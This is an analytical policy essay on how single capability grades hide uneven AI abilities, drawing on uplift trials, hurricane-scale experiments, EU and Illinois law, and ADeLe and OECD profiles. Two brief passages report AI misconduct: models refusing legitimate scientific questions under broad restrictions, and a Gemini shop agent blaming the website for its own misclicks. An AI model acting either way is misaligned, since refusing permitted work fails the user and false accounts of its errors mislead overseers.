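Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. I think the most important gap is that no human researcher attempted the questions under the same conditions. Most people would also struggle to write a publishable paper in six days. However, the agents didn't use all their time and money, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice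 of experiments and the reasoning, not the amount of work.

### One weak stage

A system whose average performance is high can still fail at a job with several stages because it can't complete one of them. A published summary of Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (2025) gives the example of a systematic review, which collects all the research on a question. An AI system might do 99% of the work very well and still be unable to finish, because it can't email researchers to ask for unpublished data from earlier studies.

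Small errors at every step also add up over a long job, but a single improvement can remove a bottleneck. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time at four of a job's five stages and 5% of the time at the fifth. It finishes about 4% of its jobs. Making the four good stages perfect would raise that to only 5%. Bringing the bad stage up to 95% would raise the share of jobs finished to 77%, while the average success rate per stage would rise only from 77% to 95%. Someone watching the average would see steady progress and be surprised when the system suddenly became useful.

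Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. He gives Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro as an example of such a problem suddenly being solved. AI systems had been building presentations with code, and the results were poor. Once the image generator was good enough, they could produce each slide as a picture, and the quality jumped.

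Some bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so no score for the system, however detailed, would measure them. If discovering a drug takes two years, and trials and approval take eight, an AI system that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the process by only a fifth.

A person can take over the weak stage only if they know which stage it is and have the skill to do it. The beginners in the laboratory often lacked both the knowledge and the skill.

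### Have newer models closed the gaps?

One objection is that these results are old. The consultants used a model from 2023, and the best models of late 2026 could probably do the task it failed. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

The reply has some direct support. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the trial's transcripts, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. But nobody appears to have repeated the whole trial with 2026 models, and better advice on a computer is the kind of evidence that misled forecasters the first time. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat in 2026, and the median forecast for the AI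 group was 7%. This may be too low, because the forecasters did not have the new analysis of the transcripts.

The research experiment is much more recent and used Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. That agent found more realistic data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Stronger models have appeared since. The team also couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model of the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited it on AI research.

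Less direct evidence suggests that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. OpenAI's agents got better at its researchers' longer tasks during 2026 but still failed at most of them. Fable 5.2 wrote a research paper for Mollick that was impressive but far too long.

The gap between a system's benchmark scores and its performance on the job can close within a year, but a higher score isn't enough to show that it has, because the score was already high when the gap existed. The only good evidence is a new test of the job itself. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year, and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million, less than the cost it gives for one well-known biology benchmark.

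### What overrating costs

Public services that overrate a system may adopt it before it works. The University of Maryland had considered giving every instructor an AI tutor for their courses, but tested it first. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90 standard deviations. Estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

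The size of the effect is puzzling. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor. If the tutor had affected only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is implausible. Either the tutor also changed how other people taught and studied, or the estimate is too high. Still, the trial does not support the natural assumption that a system good at answering questions will make a good tutor. Students mostly asked it for answers, although the university had also expected them to use it for practice tests and feedback.

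Overrating AI can also misdirect controls. If officials believe AI turns beginners into capable virologists, they may focus on beginners and neglect people who already have laboratory skills. METR points out that the trial covered only novices, and that tests of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run. Broad restrictions also do harm when they lead models to refuse legitimate scientific questions.

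In this case the error seems to have had a limited effect on people's view of the risk. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who replied lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, since good ones take months to develop. Some caution may therefore be worthwhile even if it comes from overrating a system, particularly if the system is improving fast.

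Forecasts about jobs are especially likely to go wrong when a high average hides a missing skill. In The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), the economist Alex Imas says that the effects will depend on which tasks AI automates, and how and when it does so. Suppose AI can do nine out of ten tasks in each of two occupations. In one, the tenth task is a weekly check that a single employee could do for a whole department. In the other, it is a conversation with each client halfway through every case. A forecaster who rated both as 90% automatable would predict the same job losses, but the first employer could manage with far fewer people, while the second would still need someone for every case. If AI later learned to hold those conversations, the second occupation could change very quickly, even though its rating would have risen by only ten percentage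 points.

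## How do officials use a single grade, and does it mislead them?

The EU and several American states decide which AI models their laws cover mainly by computing power and company size, so officials rarely need a capability grade for that decision and see grades mostly in reports and briefings. Some of the best evidence on how people read a single grade comes from hurricane warnings, where people who saw only the official category were much worse at naming the main danger than people who also saw a rating for each hazard.

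### What triggers the law

The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

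Computing power therefore largely determines how a model is classified, but not entirely. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and the types of input and output. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

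The Act also allows benchmarks as evidence, so a single index score could influence a decision. But the Act doesn't set a required grade, and the result is always a yes or a no. An official who learns only that a model has systemic-risk status can't tell whether anyone has found a particular dangerous ability in it or whether it just took a lot of computing power to train.

American state laws depend even less on capability. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), passed in 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Many of the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier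 AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the act with laws in California and New York that use the same two thresholds.

Illinois's threshold for training compute is ten times as high as the European Union's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU's rules but would not count as a frontier model under Illinois's, even though its abilities would be the same.

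Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although it probably took less computing power to train. The report estimates that training becomes two to six times more efficient each year. If the figure is three, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a tenth as many in just over two years. A new model with that ability could then fall outside the Illinois law.

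On the other hand, a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use, and nobody has to agree on an aggregation rule. Officials can also learn far more about the risks from the documents the Illinois law requires than from the yes-or-no status. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and undergo annual independent audits.

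### What governments read

Few ministers will read the full documents, so it matters how the summaries describe uneven abilities. The International AI Safety Report, which is meant to inform policymakers without recommending policies, states that variation in performance "makes it difficult to assess general-purpose AI capabilities with a single metric".

It gives two short lists instead of a grade. One covers things most experts agree AI can do, such as holding a fluent conversation in many languages and solving well-posed graduate-level science problems. The other covers things AI can't do, such as completing multi-day projects without help or doing useful housework with a robot.

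These lists are about as easy to remember as a level and much more informative, but they go out of date. The report's evidence ends before December 2025, and its second list includes mathematics that requires new insight. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics and finished much longer tasks. An official who still relied on the second list would underrate current systems, though it was a fair summary when the experts wrote it.

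The report also describes unevenness across cultures, which an international grade could easily hide. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. If a ministry in Addis Ababa chose a chatbot by an overall level based mostly on tests in English, it would probably overrate the system, while an American agency using the same level might not.

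A profile wouldn't solve everything. According to the report, experts have no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so policymakers have to infer what a system can do from many benchmarks. Results also depend heavily on the examples and prompts in a test, which makes it hard to prove that a system *can't* do something dangerous. A low rating for a hazard may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

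Even this report sometimes uses labels that resemble levels. It includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, three of which compare AI systems with useful assistants, expert collaborators and human-level remote workers. Each label comes with a paragraph about what the systems would and wouldn't be able to do. In the fastest scenario, for instance, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks but still mostly lags behind them at physical ones. A civil servant who has to shorten this to one line for a minister will probably keep only the label.

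### The preschooler on the chart

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner criticises a chart that uses labels of this kind. Toner was then interim head of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and had served on OpenAI's board (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025).

A chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner shows the growth in computing power behind AI. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Toner calls this scale "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". She sees the chart as the clearest example of people expecting today's unevenness to disappear. Her examples of that unevenness include a Gemini model that ran an online shop, kept misclicking and attributed the errors to the website.

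Toner thinks the unevenness could last, and some of her reasons concern the workplace more than the model. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase because it is all text. One of Toner's colleagues manages the research centre's finances, which involves using several awkward university websites, following guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to call for an exception. This work is less intellectually demanding than advanced mathematics, but putting everything the colleague knows into a prompt would be very hard.

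Another reason is that some users have opponents. An army has to expect an enemy to try to trick its AI system, whereas nobody is trying to trick the one that helps a chemist with her research. A system could therefore be ready for a science ministry but unsafe for a defence ministry, and its overall level would be the same for both.

Toner thinks the order in which abilities arrive matters most for policy, because it affects who gains power and who can respond. If AI learned to find flaws in software two years before it learned to fix them, attackers would have a dangerous head start, while the reverse order would give defenders the advantage. A chart of overall levels might rise by the same amount in both cases. Toner argues that governments and companies should push now for progress in useful areas such as cyberdefence and protection against biological threats, rather than wait for AI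 to become good at everything.

She calls these implications tentative, and her evidence consists of examples, some from models that were already a year old. Several striking weaknesses have since vanished. But her argument about policy requires only that important abilities arrive a year or two apart, which is long enough for somebody to exploit the gap. She also stresses that uneven progress could still be fast and very disruptive.

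### One number for a hurricane

Toner's argument covers what a single level leaves out but doesn't address how people react to one. A researcher could test those reactions directly by showing some people a grade and others a profile of the same thing, then comparing their decisions. The study in which experts overestimated how much AI would help laboratory beginners didn't make this comparison, but hurricane researchers have made a similar one.

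The best-known number about a hurricane is its category on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which runs from one to five and is based on maximum sustained wind speed. Yet wind causes only about 8% of hurricane deaths in the United States, according to *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025). Storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, causes 49%, and rainfall causes 27%.

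The scale used to cover surge as well. The National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010) announced that the scale would no longer give expected surge and flooding for each category. The surge ranges had often been wrong. Hurricane Charley, for instance, hit Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 storm but was very small, and its surge reached only about 7 feet. The National Hurricane Center removed the ranges to reduce public confusion and make the scale more scientifically defensible.

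Storm surge is hard to put in a category because it depends not only on the storm but also on the shape of the coast, the depth of the water and the angle of approach. In an example from the National Hurricane Center (2012), a storm causes a much greater surge on Florida's Gulf coast than an identical storm does on the Atlantic coast. Grading AI poses a similar problem, since the harm a system can do depends on who uses it and how well defended the target is.

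The change made the category a better measure of wind, but people still treated it as a measure of danger. Hurricane Florence came ashore in 2018 as a Category 1 storm, then caused devastating floods and 55 deaths. Mol and colleagues also describe a survey about Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm that brought around 30 inches of rain. Several residents said they usually leave home only for Category 3 or higher, in effect using the five-level scale as a yes-or-no test that left out rain. Many said the rain had taken them by surprise.

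### Testing the category against a profile

Mol and colleagues compared the official scale with the newer Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then combines them into an overall category that is never lower than the highest of the three. Two severe hazards can raise the overall category further, to a maximum of 6. These are four of the ten invented storms in the experiment, each with a mix of hazards similar to a real storm's.

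| Similar real storm | Wind (official category) | Surge | Rain | New overall category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fran (1996) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Katrina (2005) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Florence (2018) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Wilma (2005) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Differences as large as Katrina's and Florence's aren't rare. Among hurricanes and tropical storms that made landfall between 1996 and 2018, 31% would have ranked at least two categories higher on the new scale.

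The researchers recruited 4,000 people from coastal states at risk of hurricanes and randomly assigned them to read warnings based on either the official scale or the new one. Every warning gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. The official version added only the wind category, while the new version added a category for each hazard and an overall category. After each warning, participants named the main hazard and said how likely they would be to leave.

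People who saw the official category correctly named the main hazard for an average of 1.3 storms out of ten, compared with 3.7 for those who saw the new scale. Someone who answered "wind" every time would have got two right.

The first group's score suggests that printing the raw results next to a grade is not enough. That group could read that 31 inches of rain were forecast, but most people don't know whether that is a lot. The new version labelled it Category 5. An official who reads that a model scored 7.2% on a legal benchmark is in much the same position as the first group.

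The second group also did poorly. Participants got most of the questions wrong, even though correct answers earned them extra money and, for most of the storms, they could have found the answer by looking for the highest of three numbers in the text. A profile seems to help people understand an uneven hazard, but it doesn't ensure that they read it carefully.

The effects on people's plans were smaller and less consistent. For the four storms that the new scale put at least two categories higher, participants' intention to leave averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 under the official category. For the two storms with the same category on both scales, it averaged 2.7 with the new warnings and 3.1 with the official ones. The researchers had predicted a rise for the first group and no difference for the second, but the drop in the second group was larger than the rise in the first.

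Mol and colleagues suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds frightening until it is labelled Category 2. If so, a profile can reassure people as well as alarm them. Reassurance is useful if people were too worried before, but the new warnings also seemed to lower their intention to evacuate for Category 3 storms, the point at which many people decide to leave. Mol and colleagues say this needs more research.

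The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of a profile from that of a better single number, because the new warnings contained both. The separate ratings probably explain why more people could name the main hazard, since an overall 5 doesn't show whether the danger is wind or water. The stronger intention to leave may have come just from seeing a 5 instead of a 3. A third group that saw only the new overall category would have helped settle this.

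Jennifer Collins, one of the study's authors, helped to create the new scale (WUSF, 2025), so she had an interest in its success. However, the journal had accepted the study plan before the researchers collected the main data, which left them little room to choose flattering results afterwards. They also reported the result that went against them. A bigger limitation is that participants answered questions at home about imaginary storms, and people may behave differently when facing a real one.

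The National Hurricane Center rejected combined scales in 2012, saying they "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them". Wind and flooding call for different responses, so it preferred to describe each hazard separately. This was the agency's judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits the later finding that people struggle to identify the main hazard from one category. *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale* (Collins and Myers, 2024) also argues for separate ratings for wind, surge and rainfall, based on focus groups.

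### How far does the comparison carry?

The hurricane results suggest that when a single grade leaves out an important hazard, readers may overlook that hazard even if the raw figures are on the same page. A single grade for AI could have the same effect, since the problem lies in how people read grades and there is no obvious reason for it to apply only to weather.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to which scale would predict harm. Meteorologists can check a scale against decades of data on wind speeds, deaths and repair costs from storms. Mol and colleagues cite earlier research in which the new scale predicted the damage from past storms better than the official one. Nobody can check an AI level this way, because there is no comparable record of the harm done by systems at each level. A more detailed AI profile might look more accurate than a single level without predicting harm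 any better.

AI profiles are also harder to construct than storm profiles. Wind, surge and rain are a short, agreed list of hazards that instruments measure in miles per hour, feet and inches, but there is no agreed list of AI abilities and no natural unit for measuring them. AI companies can also train a model for the tests behind a grade, a problem that doesn't arise with storms.

The new hurricane scale always rates a storm at or above its official category, so the experiment mostly tested what happens when a grade is too low. It provides little evidence about grades that are too high, as when a benefits office buys an AI system because its average score hides a weakness with disputed claims. The participants were also residents deciding whether to leave home. Officials usually have more time, and some have expert staff who can explain what a number leaves out, so a grade may mislead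 them less. But a busy minister with a one-page briefing may be in a similar position to a resident with a short storm warning.

Researchers could find out by running a similar experiment in which officials assess AI systems with very uneven abilities. One group would see only a system's overall level, another would also see its raw benchmark scores, and a third would see the level with a rating for each hazard. Each official would then name the main risk and decide whether to buy the system, restrict it or ask for more tests. Half of the cases should involve a dangerous strength and half a costly weakness, because a format that made officials more cautious would improve their decisions about dangerous strengths without helping them tell the two apart.

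## What could officials be given instead?

Officials could get a full capability profile, a single level with some warning about what it leaves out, or a separate judgement on each hazard. The best option depends on the decision, and a single level is still the right choice for some decisions.

### What one number does well

A single number is the easiest way to see a trend. A minister who asks whether AI is improving faster than last year will struggle to get an answer from ten ratings that moved by different amounts.

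An overall score also leaves less room for selective quotation. Suppose two systems are equally good overall and each leads in 10 of 20 domains. With separate domain scores, each company's sales team can choose from ten true and flattering comparisons, whereas an overall score would give them none. This works only if somebody other than the companies sets the tests and the aggregation rule before the results come in.

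A single number is also easy to remember. The ADeLe Team think one-dimensional measures predict too little, but they call METR's work on time horizons arguably the most influential AI evaluation paper of 2025 and attribute its influence mostly to its simplicity.

A law also needs a clear threshold, such as "Level 4 or above", so that a company can work out whether a duty applies to it and a court can check. A rule that depended on an overall impression of ten ratings would be easier to dispute, which would favour the side with better lawyers.

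A single level therefore suits decisions about AI in general or about many systems at once, such as how soon to review a policy, how many specialists a regulator should hire, or which 5 of 50 new models to test in depth. Because of the general factor, it is sensible to test the five models with the highest levels, though the regulator should keep a place for any model that specialises in something dangerous. The level is much less useful for questions about a particular job or hazard.

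### Four other formats

Suppose evaluators rate a system from 1 to 5 in six domains. It gets 5 for biology, 4 for writing, 4 for calculation, 3 for conversation, 1 for planning and 1 for keeping track of a case over several days. The average is 3, so a single-level summary would be "level 3".

| Format | What the official would read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | All six ratings | The reader has to know which ratings matter |
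| Level with peak and floor | 3; highest 5 (biology), lowest 1 (planning, case tracking) | Leaves out everything in between |
| Level with a measure of spread | 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 | Doesn't show what the system is good or bad at |
| Verdicts by hazard | Biological weapons: extra safeguards needed. Cyberattack: below the threshold | Every hazard needs its own expert tests |

A full profile can also mislead officials if its labels don't mean what they appear to mean. The ADeLe Team found that the same model can score above 90% on one test and below 15% on a more demanding one, although both are meant to measure reasoning. An official who reads "reasoning: 4" needs an example of a task at that level.

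Reporting the peak and floor alongside the single level adds only one line and warns readers not to rely too heavily on the level. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both, because companies' safety policies focus mainly on dangerous peaks, while a rising floor may make new peaks more likely. But if the invented system were slightly better at poetry than at biology, the summary would list poetry as the peak and omit biology.

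A measure of spread, such as the jaggedness index, is the most compact warning but also the least informative. If we subtract each of the invented system's ratings from 6, we get a system that is excellent at planning and very poor at biology. The average is still 3 and the standard deviation 1.5, so an official would read the same summary for two systems with opposite strengths.

A separate verdict for each hazard comes closest to showing an official what to do, because domain thresholds already link each result to a set of safeguards. But these verdicts don't help someone who wants to know whether the system can answer letters.

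### Matching abilities to demands

A profile is much more useful next to a description of what a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ADeLe that rates tasks and systems on the same scales. In the paper's simplest example, a system has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task demands level 4 in the second ability and the system only reaches level 2.

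The full method has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. One scale reflects how long a competent person would need for the task. Another reflects how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a common one. Each scale has a written guide that describes its levels, from 0 to "5 or above", with examples. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

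The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one for that knowledge. They then fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3.

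Llama got 62% of those questions right. If the testers had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not have changed. A benchmark score depends on how many hard questions the designers happened to include, a problem that the ability measure largely avoids.

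Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict which questions the model would get right, based on the demand ratings and an estimate of how easy each question is to guess. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that the program rated success as more likely on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

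| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question texts | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of each question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The advantage of demand ratings grows as questions become less familiar, which is when officials most need predictions. The predicted probabilities were also close to the true success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

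The comparison with the average score is less impressive than it looks, because an average gives the same prediction for every question and so must have an AUROC of 0.5. A stronger baseline would combine one overall ability score with a difficulty rating for each question, as Epoch AI's index does for whole benchmarks, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Zhou and colleagues respond that most such methods can't rate the difficulty of a question no model has attempted. They also found that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as all of them, so a fairly short profile may be enough.

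On new benchmarks, the predictions were worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1 (AUROC 0.71), than for GPT-4o (0.83), partly because the collection had few questions hard enough to challenge o1. Today's models are much stronger. The ADeLe Team, who published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026, acknowledge that the original scales and questions need updating. The test questions were also all text, and predicting the answer to an exam question is easier than predicting whether an agent will finish a two-week project.

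### Profiles for the workplace

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026 by a mainly Cambridge-based team, applied the same idea to jobs. Two AI models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions for the capabilities needed to answer them, and the team estimated the capability profiles of six Google and OpenAI systems from their answers. Separately, 410 employees in six areas of work chose the five activities that mattered most in their jobs. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities that a "robot helper" would need most.

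All six profiles show strong language and weak action planning, but this pattern isn't visible in the raw results. The systems correctly answered 57% of the questions that required planning and 59% of those that required language. These scores are close because nearly every question required both. The gap in the profiles comes from a statistical model that infers which demand caused each failure. In simulations, the model recovered known profiles well, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the simulations relied on the same assumptions as the model. The team doesn't assume that level 4 in one capability is equivalent to level 4 in another.

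Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 work activities. This is good evidence for using a single number, since an employer choosing between these six systems could have picked the one with the highest overall level and ignored the profiles. But it was an easy choice, because most of the other systems were older or smaller models.

The profiles were more useful for deciding which tasks to try first. At one company, where 35 employees answered, communicating and researching looked most promising, while problem solving and using computers were important but less suited to the systems. But the researchers divided high from low suitability at the median, so about half the tasks will always be rated highly suitable, however capable AI is.

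Employees had rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work demanded, so the team could only compare tasks in this way. A receptionist may consider memory essential even though the job only requires remembering a few names. The scores therefore can't be converted into a chance of success, and the team recommends using them to choose what to pilot. The tests also covered models without tools, and tools could make up for some of the weaknesses.

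### The OECD's gap index

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the OECD's nine ratings of AI with the requirements of whole occupations to produce an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the work needs. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026).

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures for other groups, including 2.0 for production jobs, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and teaching jobs, and 6.4 for community and social services.

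The gap index is also a single number, so it can hide the same kind of detail as an overall level. If the index adds up the shortfalls, a gap of 2 could mean that AI is two levels short in handling objects, or one level short in both language and social interaction. A ministry would respond to these differently, because progress in robots may come at a different time from progress in chatbots. A small gap also doesn't mean that any one machine could do the job, since the OECD's ratings, which describe AI as it stood in 2024, combine different types of AI.

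The OECD stresses that its index measures potential exposure and doesn't forecast job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, warns that results vary widely with the method and that recent capability-based measures tend to give high exposure scores to analytical and managerial jobs. The OECD's index, by contrast, puts chief executives and lawyers among the least exposed. A ministry relying on only one measure could easily retrain the wrong people.

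### One profile, three officials

The system with a level of 3 can show what different officials need. Suppose each rating is the highest level at which the system works reliably, and a government is considering using the system to draft standard letters or to manage appeals from start to finish.

| | System's rating | Needed to draft letters | Needed to manage appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 0 | 0 |
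| Writing | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Calculation | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Conversation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Case tracking | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total shortfall** | | **0** | **4** |

A biosecurity official needs to see the system's 5 for biology. An overall "Level 3" would have suggested a middling system that needed no special attention. The 5 is a good reason to order a test of what people can do with the system's help, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. Beginners in the laboratory trial gained much less from expert-level models than forecasters expected. The official should therefore base any restrictions on the test result.

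A procurement officer needs to know how far a system falls short on each ability the job requires. The single level would be wrong about both jobs. A level 3 system looks too weak to draft letters, which requires a 4 for writing, although it can do the work. The same system looks just good enough to manage appeals, which requires nothing above 3, but it would lose track of the cases. If the ratings came from ADeLe, the officer would also want the system's abilities to exceed the job's demands by some margin, because an ability equal to the demand would mean only about an even chance of success.

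A labour ministry needs to know how many people do each kind of work and which missing AI abilities protect their jobs. Here, letter drafting is already exposed, while appeals work depends on planning and case tracking. Suppose next year's version gains four points in total. It will be able to manage appeals if planning and case tracking each rise by two, but not if all the gains are in writing, calculation and conversation. The average rises from 3 to about 3.7 either way, so a ministry that tracked only the level couldn't tell whether thousands of caseworkers were about to face competition.

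### Objections to profiles

Profiles may confuse people. Morris and colleagues concede this, and suggest that the 10 to 20 categories in leading theories of human cognition are manageable. Even that is a lot for a one-page briefing, since readers of hurricane warnings struggled with three ratings. A sensible compromise would be to give officials the overall level and the three or four ratings relevant to the decision, with the rest in an annex. Somebody would have to choose those ratings, though, and could leave an important one in the annex by mistake.

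Advocates can also quote whichever rating suits them. A company might advertise the 5 for biology to drug developers, while a union opposed to automation quotes the 1 for planning, and both figures would be accurate. Publishing the whole profile lets others see what an advocate left out, but few people will check. It would help more if officials wrote down which abilities mattered to a decision before they saw any results. The procurement officer could publish the requirements for managing appeals before inviting bids, and a supplier would then gain nothing from advertising its biology rating.

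A deeper problem is that categories taken from human psychology may miss abilities that people lack. No intelligence test for people measures how well someone works as a thousand copies at once, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 worked this way when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Evaluators can add categories for such abilities only once someone has thought of them. Tests of outcomes help because they count a result, such as breaking into a simulated company network, whether or not the system's method corresponds to any human skill. The workplace researchers similarly acknowledge that employees described what their work demands of a person, while an AI system may do the same work in another way.

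Finally, ratings can be out of date within months. This applies to single levels too, though a statistical index is easier to update than a set of expert judgments. Matching has an advantage because the demands of a job change much more slowly than AI does. Once somebody has described what managing appeals requires, evaluators only have to retest the systems, though they will need harder questions as models improve. A profile should always include the test date and model version.

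### Testing the formats on officials

The hurricane research suggests an experiment with officials, which would need a fair way to mark their answers. Researchers could take real AI systems from a year or two ago, remove their names, and ask officials to predict the results of tests that took place after the systems were rated. Those results would already be known, so nobody would have to decide which judgment sounded wisest.

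The researchers would randomly assign officials to see a single level, a full profile or a verdict on each hazard, and give them five minutes per system. Each official would assess 12 systems: four with fairly even capabilities, four with a dangerous strength and four with a serious weakness. For each system, the official would estimate the chance that it gives significant help with a stated kind of attack, and the chance that it completes a stated office job at least eight times in ten. The official would also decide whether to restrict the system and whether to buy it.

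A simple way to score the estimates is to square the difference between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident estimates that turn out wrong score badly. An official who gives a system an 80% chance of doing the job gets 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The researchers should report scores for the hazard questions and the job questions separately, because hazard verdicts contain almost no information about office work and a combined score would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the researchers had asked.

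About 100 officials in each group would be enough to find a moderate effect. If the share of correct decisions varied between officials with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 15 × √(2/100), or about 2.1 points. The study would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

The most useful comparison would be between the profile and the hazard verdicts on questions about attacks. If officials with a profile did as well as those with the verdicts, one document could serve both security and procurement. If they overlooked the dangerous rating in the profile, governments should keep separate hazard verdicts. If officials who saw only a level did as well as everyone else on the uneven systems, the extra work of compiling profiles for them would be hard to justify.
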